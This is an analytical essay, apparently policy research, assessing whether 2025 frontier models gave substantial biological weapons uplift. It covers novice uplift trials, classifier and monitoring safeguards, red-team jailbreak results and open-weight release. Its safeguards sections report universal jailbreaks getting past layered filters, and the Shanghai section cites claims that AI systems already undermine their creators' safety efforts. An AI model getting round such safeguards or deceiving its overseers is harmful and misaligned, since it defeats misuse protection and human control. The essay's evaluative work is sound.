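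Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, focuses on the practical skill that laboratory work requires. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn to move small amounts of liquid accurately. Olvera also cites Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack. The cult had an estimated $1 billion and its own microbiologists, but when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop, it harmed no one. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, likewise writes that the possibility of biological weapons made with AI's help "remains distant".

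Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that a laboratory able to build synthetic viruses is very expensive to set up and run, and that anyone who tried to acquire one would probably attract attention. As far as the reviewers could tell, the companies' tests barely addressed these obstacles.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the sceptics' view outright. They argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by assuming that an attacker needs tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They try to identify what makes such technical projects succeed, and argue that language models can describe those elements. After long conversations with three models from 2024, they concluded that such models could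 already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, the precautions of 2025 came a year late. But they judged the models' guidance without having a novice follow it, and the sceptics say accurate guidance is insufficient. The Norwegian case also involves chemistry, and biology may leave less room for error because stray microbes multiply, unlike chemical impurities.

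Jasper Götting of SecureBio has a more modest reply that fits the test results more easily. He told Transformer that seeing o3's score on the virology test led him to think that some of what scientists call tacit knowledge may be knowledge that no single person can hold in mind without years of experience. The Belfer Center at Harvard also thinks language models can substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades to acquire.

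The sceptics' examples have weaknesses too. The Soviet factory had to meet a state's standards, which were probably higher than a terrorist's. One reader who had worked with DNA thought that Olvera's essay exaggerated the difficulty of routine laboratory work and that Aum Shinrikyo's "freakish incompetence" might not recur. Olvera does not think the barrier is permanent, and even the most sceptical experts interviewed for the essay expected laboratory robots to erode it eventually.

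According to Nolan, Boaz Barak of OpenAI argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. Anthropic adds that standard equipment and supplies have become cheaper and easier to get. Both companies have an interest in presenting their models as powerful, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is hard to dispute.

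The two sides disagree about how much of the missing skill a person can learn from words. High scores on troubleshooting tests suggest that a person can learn more this way than the sceptics used to think. However, these tests do not measure whether a beginner can carry out the advice. In a large laboratory trial, novices with a chatbot did not do significantly better than novices without one, which supports the sceptics for models of mid-2025.

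Sceptics sometimes add that biological attacks are extremely rare. According to Transformer, nearly 10,000 people a year earn doctorates in biology and biomedicine in the United States alone, and hardly any of them become terrorists. This is reassuring but has little bearing on the red line, because the Beijing clause is about what people are able to do, whatever they intend.

The clause also covers all "actors", including experts, and the physical defence is weakest for them. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. A disgruntled virologist already has the training and may have a laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, though she thinks they would still have to do the experiments. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that the 2025 models turned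 beginners into weapon makers, but a much weaker one to doubt that they helped experts.

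## How much AI models help novices in controlled trials

Researchers can test part of the dispute over skill by comparing novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet. In some trials the novices work in a laboratory, and in others they answer questions or write plans. Novices with a model did several times better on the written tasks, but they were no more likely to complete a sequence of laboratory work.

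Anthropic and OpenAI had very little evidence from controlled trials when they decided on their precautions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven AI developers, lists only one such trial, Anthropic's small planning trial for Opus 4. OpenAI published its quiz study with ChatGPT agent the same month. The larger trials all came out after GPT-5's release in August.

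### Five laboratory tasks

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants, while earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer. It ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, starting in late June 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Half studied biology or a related science, about a third studied another technical subject, and the rest came from the humanities and other fields.

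The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' misuse filters. Claude Opus 4 was available from the start and GPT-5 from its release on 7 August, so the trial covered two of the models in dispute.

Everyone had safety training, four hours of practice with AI models, and up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless stand-ins. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a virus that causes no disease, and measure an amount of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could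 try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose before the trial, was how many people completed all three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with access to models completed all three, as did five people without access.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
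|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Most of the single-task percentages can be calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report. Each interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, and all of them include 1, the true ratio if the models made no difference.

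Models helped most clearly with growing cells. People who had them succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts, but the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, with 80% succeeding with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). This second result deserves some caution because excluding people who dropped out weakens the benefit of random assignment, and because the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons.

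People with models also got further in the tasks they failed to finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. These 22 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. When the researchers analysed each task as a whole, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

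### How "not significant" can hide a large effect

The main result showed no significant difference between the groups, but it is compatible with a large difference in either direction. The figure was 5.2% for people with models and 6.6% for people with only the internet, so people with models did slightly worse. The ratio of the two is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the right figure for people with only the internet, the true figure for people with models could be as low as 1.6% or as high as 17%.

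The range is so wide because only nine people in the trial completed the three central tasks. If the internet group had still had five successes, the group with models would have needed 13 for a significant difference under the test that Hong and colleagues used. With 12, people with models would have succeeded 2.4 times as often, but the difference would still not have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.06.

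The researchers had expected many more successes, and planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would complete the central tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted 12% and 27%.

Because the actual success rates were so low, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. Odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling them here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial had roughly a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%.

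The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of at least some benefit is 85.5%. (The top of this range matches the top of the earlier one by coincidence.) The 1.4 estimate is probably the trial's most useful number, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the estimate draws partly on the liquid-measuring task, which most people managed with or without a model.

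Active Site, which ran the trial, drew a similar conclusion. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports "some confidence there was not a large effect" and signs of a modest one. That is fair if "large" means more than about 2.6 times. Anthropic's limit for an acceptable result in its planning trial was just above that, at 2.8 times, but it applied to scores on written plans, and an equivalent limit for laboratory work could be quite different.

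### Wrong advice

Hong and colleagues also found that participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less confident in them, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

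On the DNA task, participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. This was partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and beginners had little chance of noticing the errors.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analyzed the participants' conversations with the models for SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, which suggested that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that 2026 models are more accurate, recommending the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model got both wrong.

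Many participants did not get good advice, so the trial gives sceptics weaker evidence that good advice is not enough to replace practical skill. The poor advice does less to weaken the defence of the 2025 releases, because a model that misleads a novice gives little uplift, whatever the reason. But the trial is now a poor guide to newer models, and another trial would be needed to find out whether better advice helps novices finish more of the work.

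### Novices on paper

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions, written problems and programming tasks from eight sets of biology tests. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Specialists had taken four of the test sets without AI, and novices with models beat them on three.

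The 4.16 may well be a ratio of odds rather than scores, because Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gain on any one test was about four times, and an average should not exceed the largest gain. An odds ratio of 4.16 would take a novice from 10% correct to about 32%. That is still a big improvement, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1.

Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between working with and without models, so very few people gave a large share of the answers. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task. Some participants already had experience testing language models. For one virology problem, the researchers gave both groups the published paper it was based on, which probably reduced the gap between them.

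The study is weak evidence about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released the model halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. Most participants relied on other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had their ordinary safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from them.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Some novices evidently asked poor questions or rejected good answers. On a written test, a novice who copies the model's answer gets the model's score, so part of the measured uplift may be the model's own knowledge. Copying an answer is not enough in a laboratory test that requires the novice to produce a dish of living cells.

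The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar result for a more practical writing task. People without scientific training wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

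Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported 4.7 times the odds as "almost five times more likely", which is a different claim. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the group with models had done so, or 2.7 times as many people. If half of the internet group had, the figure would be 82%, or 1.6 times as many. Transformer also wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the ability in a real laboratory, but according to the institute, the laboratory work consisted of trying out selected protocols to check its feasibility scores.

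According to Transformer, the institute has also found in internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This is consistent with the Cambridge trial, in which a few novices succeeded, some with models and some without. To show uplift, the institute would need to compare its novices with people who had no model. It says it aims to publish more of these results.

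### Trained biologists

Anthropic's later trials have limited relevance to novices because the participants were biologists with doctorates or equivalent training, though they had no experience with weapons. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a virology uplift trial as a test for ASL-4, the safety level above the one Anthropic had applied to Opus 4, and the company ran similar trials for its next models. Participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA.

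Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from the first half of 2026, Anthropic compared three generations:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 16 hours over 4 days | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 hours over 3 days | 6.6 |
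| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | Not stated | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet, but nobody in either group wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided in advance that a result would be notable only if the protocols averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and the best one from the Mythos Preview group had two.

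These averages are rough. Opus 4.6 is a stronger model than Opus 4.5, yet the people using it made more mistakes, perhaps because they had one less day or by chance. As with Zhang and colleagues' novices, the people added little, since Mythos Preview did about as well alone as trained biologists did with its help.

It is also hard to know how much a fall from 6.6 failures to 4.3 matters in practice. Someone who followed either protocol exactly would fail, but a trained person in a real laboratory would notice and correct some of the mistakes, and the better model's protocol would have fewer to correct. Anthropic adds that even with a perfect protocol, there is a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out, because it is difficult for experts.

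Anthropic no longer listed this trial among its tests when it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Instead, five teams of three people tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic calls the teams non-expert, although it describes them in its list of tests as combining subject expertise, skill with language models and operational knowledge. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in acquiring and producing an agent, and every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise on chemical weapons, people with doctorates in other fields did significantly better with AI help than a group with only the internet. This is better evidence on chemistry than Manheim had for his claim about novices, but the participants were not novices and worked only on paper.

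In one Anthropic study, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours. Every pair used a model, so this estimate is the only measure of how much AI helped.

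When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, teams with a specialist did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell which teams those were. The company also asked some of its own science fellows to plan a new or enhanced biological agent with the model's help. Graders rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. A novice would be less able than any of these participants to ask useful questions or catch errors.

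### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

Written trials leave out practical skill, materials and persistence, as Anthropic conceded about its planning trial. The UK AI Security Institute similarly criticizes short knowledge questions because they do not test whether a model can guide someone through a complex experiment. Its longer protocol tasks are better, but they still do not include carrying out the experiment.

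Written and laboratory tests are also scored differently. A grader gives credit for each correct part of a plan, but an attempt to produce a virus earns none unless it succeeds. In the Cambridge trial, people with models did better when measured step by step, roughly as a grader would mark a protocol, but they did not finish more often. The written and laboratory results are therefore compatible, and a model may well help a beginner with most parts of a job that the beginner still cannot complete.

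Laboratory trials differ from real attacks in ways that can make the tasks harder or easier. Hong and colleagues gave participants at most 156 hours and forbade them to study the tasks at home, whereas a determined attacker could take longer. The participants were mostly students paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. But the researchers also made the work easier than an attacker's by supplying a working laboratory and the right materials, simplifying the DNA task, and not asking anyone to join the tasks into one continuous process. These conditions affected both groups, so it is hard to tell whether a more realistic trial would have found a larger or smaller ratio.

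Laboratory trials also take so long that their results will usually be about models people have already been using for some time. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. A company can run a written trial in a few days for every new model, which is a good reason to use one, but it cannot wait eight weeks for novices to grow cells and several more months for the analysis.

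### What counts as a substantial increase

Written trials are more direct evidence than laboratory trials if "design" in the Beijing clause is read strictly, because people design largely on paper. Laboratory trials are better evidence if the word is read broadly.

In the written trials, models from 2025 greatly improved novices' performance on biology questions and on at least one kind of protocol. This does not show that a novice could design a weapon, because most of the tasks involved knowledge of existing biology. In Anthropic's later trials on new threats, participants were better trained and used stronger models, but their plans still had serious gaps. On the strict reading of the red line, the evidence is therefore against a breach in 2025, at least through novices.

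For production, the Cambridge trial could have detected only a very large increase. It found none, and its best estimate of 1.4 times is modest. The results are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase but consistent with a doubling, which some people would call substantial. Others would point out that going from 6.6% to 13% still leaves most novices unable to do the work, even with a laboratory provided.

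The trial also cannot rule out that Opus 4 or GPT-5 individually helps novices, because participants could switch freely between models. By amount of text generated, OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of use, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

Hong and colleagues began their trial five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running. The modest result, published in 2026, is good evidence on whether the models had given novices a large advantage in the laboratory, and on that question it favours the companies. It cannot show that the precautions of 2025 were excessive, because nobody could have known the result when the companies took them.

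The trial tested only novices, so it cannot show how much a model helps people with more training. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who already know the field can judge a model's suggestions and ask better questions, which many of their novices could not. Anthropic's experts consistently built largely feasible scenarios with Mythos Preview, and the typical expert thought the model saved meaningful time. That was a later model, and such experts could have found workable routes without it, but the Beijing clause covers them as well.

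## Whether safeguards keep a released model within the line

Hong and colleagues gave their novices models without misuse filters, and Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of their own biology tests in a similar way. The versions of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 released to the public usually refuse dangerous requests, and they came with filters and staff who could close users' accounts. These protections may settle whether a company crossed the line if the Beijing clause concerns what people can get from the product, but they are irrelevant if it concerns what the model could do without them.

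### The bare model or the product

The scientists' wording supports both readings. IDAIS applied the Beijing lines to "developed or deployed systems", and in Venice it again referred to systems that developers "develop or deploy". A system that a company has developed but not deployed has no public users and may not have filters yet, so these phrases suggest that the lines apply to the model without safeguards.

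Other parts of the texts better support applying the line to the product rather than to the model's capability alone. The Beijing line on deception forbids a system from misleading people about its "likelihood or capability to cross" the other lines. That wording would be odd if having a dangerous capability were already a breach. The Venice signatories also asked for monitoring after release, and for automatic checks that shut a model down when someone uses it outside the conditions its safety case assumes. Neither would help a developer comply if the capability alone broke the rule.

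The word "developed" can still make sense on the product reading, because staff could misuse an unreleased model or thieves could steal it, and either could increase somebody's ability to make a weapon. On this reading, a company would have to secure the models it keeps as well as filter the ones it sells. This seems the best way to reconcile the two statements, though nobody has confirmed that the signatories intended it.

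Whether the 2025 releases stayed within the line depends on whether they are judged as bare models or as products with safeguards. As bare models, Opus 4 and GPT-5 probably stayed within it if "design" is read strictly, because testers found that they gave little help with new threats. If "design" is read broadly, the answer is unclear, because Opus 4 greatly improved novices' plans but the effect in the laboratory trial was modest at most. As products, the models stayed within the line even on the broad reading, provided the safeguards worked. OpenAI's case for releasing ChatGPT agent already depended on its safeguards working.

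### Anthropic's layers

Anthropic had long trained its models to refuse dangerous requests. But it recalls that when it wrote the ASL-3 standard, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's protections on nearly every question in a field, and the worst kind does so without making the answers less accurate. ASL-3 is mainly meant to make such jailbreaks rare.

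The main new safeguard is a set of real-time classifiers, separate language models that check the user's messages and Claude's replies and block a reply if it contains certain harmful information. Anthropic listed prohibited uses, uses that might be legitimate but are close to prohibited ones, and clearly harmless uses. It then generated synthetic examples of all three and trained the classifiers on them.

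More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards, which is too late to block an answer but can detect that someone has found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, and its contractors monitor public forums and black markets for them. When a new method is found, the company has a language model write many variations on it and retrains the classifiers to recognise them. In a test on past attacks, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Training a new classifier took under an hour, but deploying it can take days.

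Some researchers need answers that the filters block. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from some filters after checking its legitimacy, security and record, and it continues to monitor the organisation's use. These customers get a product closer to the bare model. Many of them are presumably experts, and the Beijing clause covers experts like any other "actors".

These safeguards don't help if somebody steals the model's weights and runs it elsewhere. Anthropic therefore added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the large files. It described this limit as preliminary.

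The measures have deliberate gaps. Anthropic does not aim to stop people from getting single public facts, such as the formula of a known nerve agent, or to defend against jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. It assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it admits that its protection is weaker against anyone who needs only a little help. At first, the real-time filters covered only biology.

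Anthropic's security measures were meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights. They were not designed to stop state hackers who specifically target the company or insiders who have access. The policy excludes states on the grounds that the model should not add much to their ability to do harm, but this doesn't address a state that passes stolen weights to others. Anthropic considered the possibility that stolen weights would be widely released, but thought it unlikely.

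### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, and to keep their answers general on research with both peaceful and hostile uses. Two automated monitors check the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and the final output. According to OpenAI, the faster monitor picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for suspicious accounts, which OpenAI can ban and, in extreme cases, report to the police.

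These safeguards cover more than OpenAI's High threshold does. They restrict help with designing or modifying a self-replicating biological agent, and OpenAI planned for experts as well as novices. This makes them closer than the threshold to the Beijing clause, which includes "design" and does not limit which "actors" it covers. But the safeguards are narrower on chemistry. The first monitor forwards only conversations about biology, so OpenAI would need another way to catch a conversation purely about chemical weapons.

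GPT-5 brought a new difficulty because developers could build it into their own products. OpenAI says it can be hard to tell whether a developer or one of the developer's customers is asking the dangerous questions. OpenAI gave developers a way to label their users so that it could block one person without cutting off a whole business. It did not treat any of its fast "Instant" models as High, and bring them under the same regime, until GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026.

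### How well the protections held

Ordinary refusals had been a weak barrier for most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. OpenAI published a score for each layer of its new protections. ChatGPT agent's training produced a safe response to 87.9% of the prompts that expert testers had used to try to defeat it. The first monitor caught 96% of biology-related material, and the second caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples in a deliberately hard set. If the layers failed independently, between 2% and 3% of the hardest requests would get through all of them. The true figure could be quite different, because OpenAI tested the layers on different material and attackers look for requests that defeat every layer at once.

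Anthropic reported results from a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

Anthropic protected Opus 4 with different classifiers. They are smaller and block fewer harmless requests, but Anthropic warns that they may be less robust. The change was made for a good reason. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many legitimate questions, and an updated version that raised refusals by only 0.38%. The challenge was also easier than a real attack in one way, because a grader told participants whether their answers were good enough.

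Successful attacks usually got worse answers than an unguarded model gave, with about 70% as many marks across the eight questions. Anthropic calls the unguarded scores "consistently much higher", although the attackers' answers scored slightly better on one question. Participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so they might have got more detail if they had kept trying.

Anthropic gave mostly automated test results for the classifiers it was preparing to release. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that applied known jailbreaks to harmful biology questions. Known jailbreaks are easier to block than new ones, and the company's bounty programme and other testing found a small number of new ones that were potentially effective. Anthropic wrote that it had remedies for all of them.

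Outsiders also attacked OpenAI's protections. They included FAR.AI, a research organisation, participants on Gray Swan's testing platform, and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Who attacked | System | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial weaknesses, none of which defeated every layer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Early versions of ChatGPT agent | Four rounds | Seven general methods, which OpenAI patched |
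| 19 biologists under contract to OpenAI | GPT-5, through developer access | About 380 hours | 46 reports, three with practically useful content that the monitor would have blocked |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5, through developer access | 80 hours | One possible way past the monitors, with much worse answers |
| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports; the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 examples OpenAI reviewed |
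| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5 | Not stated | Several ways past the model's refusals, one of which also defeated every other layer |

The institute's result for GPT-5 is the most serious. OpenAI was still patching the model's safeguards against that last method when it published the system card. It argued, plausibly, that anyone developing the method would have set off many warnings and eventually lost the account. The institute also had inside information about the monitors that an attacker would lack. But OpenAI also claimed in the card that, with these safeguards, users "cannot cause severe harm" along the routes it had foreseen. A known weakness makes "cannot" too strong, and the Beijing statement asks developers for a convincing demonstration.

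Anthropic's record is similar. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) acknowledges that American and British government testers found weaknesses in the company's classifiers both before and after release, and that one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards. These testers also had privileged access, including to internal documents and unprotected models.

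The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement of the findings.

Several hours is very little for someone who plans to spend months on a weapon. But the people who can find jailbreaks are mostly not the people who need help with biology, so much of the danger comes from published jailbreaks. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At one day in five, a patient novice would have unfiltered help on about six days a month.

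Whether six days is enough depends on how the novice uses them. Anthropic thinks an attacker would need steady advice for weeks, which would make occasional access much less useful. It concedes it cannot be confident about this, because someone might get a good plan quickly and carry it out alone.

The 2025 safeguards therefore let some help through, but probably not enough to give ordinary users what the novices in the unfiltered trials had. The Beijing clause forbids only a *substantial* increase in ability, so it allows for some failures. If the line applies to the product as released, with its safeguards, the companies have the stronger case that they stayed within it, although they did not prove it.

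### Models anyone can download

Filters and account bans stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately, without monitoring. The model may still refuse dangerous requests at first, but users can train it not to. Anthropic concedes in its safeguards policy that it may be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass tests of its protections after such a release. It then makes no difference whether one judges the bare model or the product, because the public has the bare model.

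If tests cannot rule out that an open-weight (downloadable) model would meaningfully help novices, its developer cannot solve the problem by adding filters and has to either withhold the weights or accept the risk.

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. Transformer reported that the institute also saw more limited progress in defending open models against misuse. The estimate of the gap is for general ability, so it can only suggest when open models might have caught up in biology:

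| Closed model | Released | Open equivalent expected, if biology follows the general gap |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | August to December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2025 to April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | June to October 2026 |

The row for o3 is awkward for OpenAI because GPT-5 scored about the same as o3 on most biology tests. An open model with similar knowledge could therefore have appeared within months of GPT-5's release, or at about the same time. If so, GPT-5's biological safeguards only briefly prevented people from getting this level of help.

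A model's biological ability could lag behind its general ability, for instance if developers left dangerous material out of the training data. Direct evidence on this is scarcer than it is for the designated models, partly because Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the main open-weight developers, were among the companies whose silence on biological testing Ho and Berg had noted.

A year later, in *Red Lines*, written for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. He included biological weapons among the concerns these systems raise, but complained that the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models.

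One of the seven developers is Zhipu, whose head, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement. In February 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5 with open weights, and Remler reports that it scored just behind Claude Opus 4.5, an ASL-3 model, on popular coding tests. Coding scores are poor evidence of what a model knows about viruses. But if GLM-5 was nearly as close in biology, Zhipu gave everyone roughly the same biological capabilities that Anthropic had put behind filters.

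The argument from safeguards still had some force in 2025, even though a novice whom Claude refuses can download another model. The clause applies to each AI system, so another developer's release does not make Opus 4 a system that helps people make weapons. The general gap also suggests that open models had not matched Opus 4 when Anthropic released it, so its filters were probably withholding something that people could not yet download. Even a delay of a few months gives governments and laboratories some time to prepare.

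The argument weakens with time. A company can point to the safeguards on its closed models to show that it stayed within the line, but those safeguards can't keep the ability to assist with weapons out of the public's hands for long. Under their policies, either Anthropic or OpenAI could eventually cite a rival without safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

A model that is eight months behind American ones can still cross the line. Remler argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far behind they are. The Beijing clause likewise has no exception for models that reach a capability after others do. The companies measure uplift by comparing every model with a fixed past year. By that method, an open model that matches Opus 4 gives a novice as much uplift as Opus 4 would without its safeguards.

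Participants in the Cambridge trial had mid-2025 models without misuse filters, roughly what someone could have downloaded in early 2026 if the general gap between closed and open models held. The trial's modest result suggests that open models of that generation did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about open equivalents of Opus 4.6, which may have existed by the autumn of 2026. According to Tsinghua University, the scientists asked states in their London declaration to recognise the spread of AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat.

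A company that finds a serious flaw in a closed model can change its filters or withdraw it. In Beijing, IDAIS asked for government "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". A government could use such levers before a developer publishes a model's weights, but it has no practical way to recall the model from everyone who has already downloaded it.

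## What the scientists said afterwards

No one is responsible for ruling on breaches of the Beijing red lines, so the nearest substitute is what the people who drew them have written since. The four founders of IDAIS (Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang) have signed three more joint texts since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The signatories did not state in any of them whether an AI system had crossed the weapons line, but by April 2026 they were making claims about biology that come fairly close to its wording.

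### Shanghai, July 2025

IDAIS met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, two months after Anthropic released Opus 4 and five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The scientists discussed AI systems that deceive people and might escape human control, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' record of the meetings. The organisers' summary of the resulting statement does not mention weapons.

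The signatories asked for new "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted developers to test models rigorously before release and monitor them afterwards, and researchers to work on systems that are safe by design. The Beijing weapons clause is not verifiable, because it has no baseline and no measure of "substantially".

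Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about the World AI Conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the meeting, describes the proposed lines as "behavioral". That description suits deception better than weapons assistance, because a tester can check whether a model lies to its developers by watching the model, but how much it helps someone design a weapon also depends on that person's abilities. A limit on behaviour also favours testing the product rather than the model alone.

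The signatories described deception as a current problem, emphasising that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI noted that earlier IDAIS statements had described the risks as largely in the future. One of the five Beijing lines is about deceiving makers and regulators, so the signatories came close to reporting a breach of that line. But they didn't call it a breach, and asked for new lines instead.

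Twelve of the 24 Beijing signatories also signed the Shanghai statement, as did Anthropic's Sam Bowman and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. A consensus text that developers' staff have to sign is unlikely to include an accusation against a developer, so the lack of any mention of Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent is weak evidence that the scientists found the releases acceptable. People in Shanghai were still concerned about weapons. At the conference that week, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated Chinese think tank, warned explicitly that people could misuse advanced AI for CBRN weapons. A director at the same think tank had signed the IDAIS statement.

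### The Global Call and its weapons example

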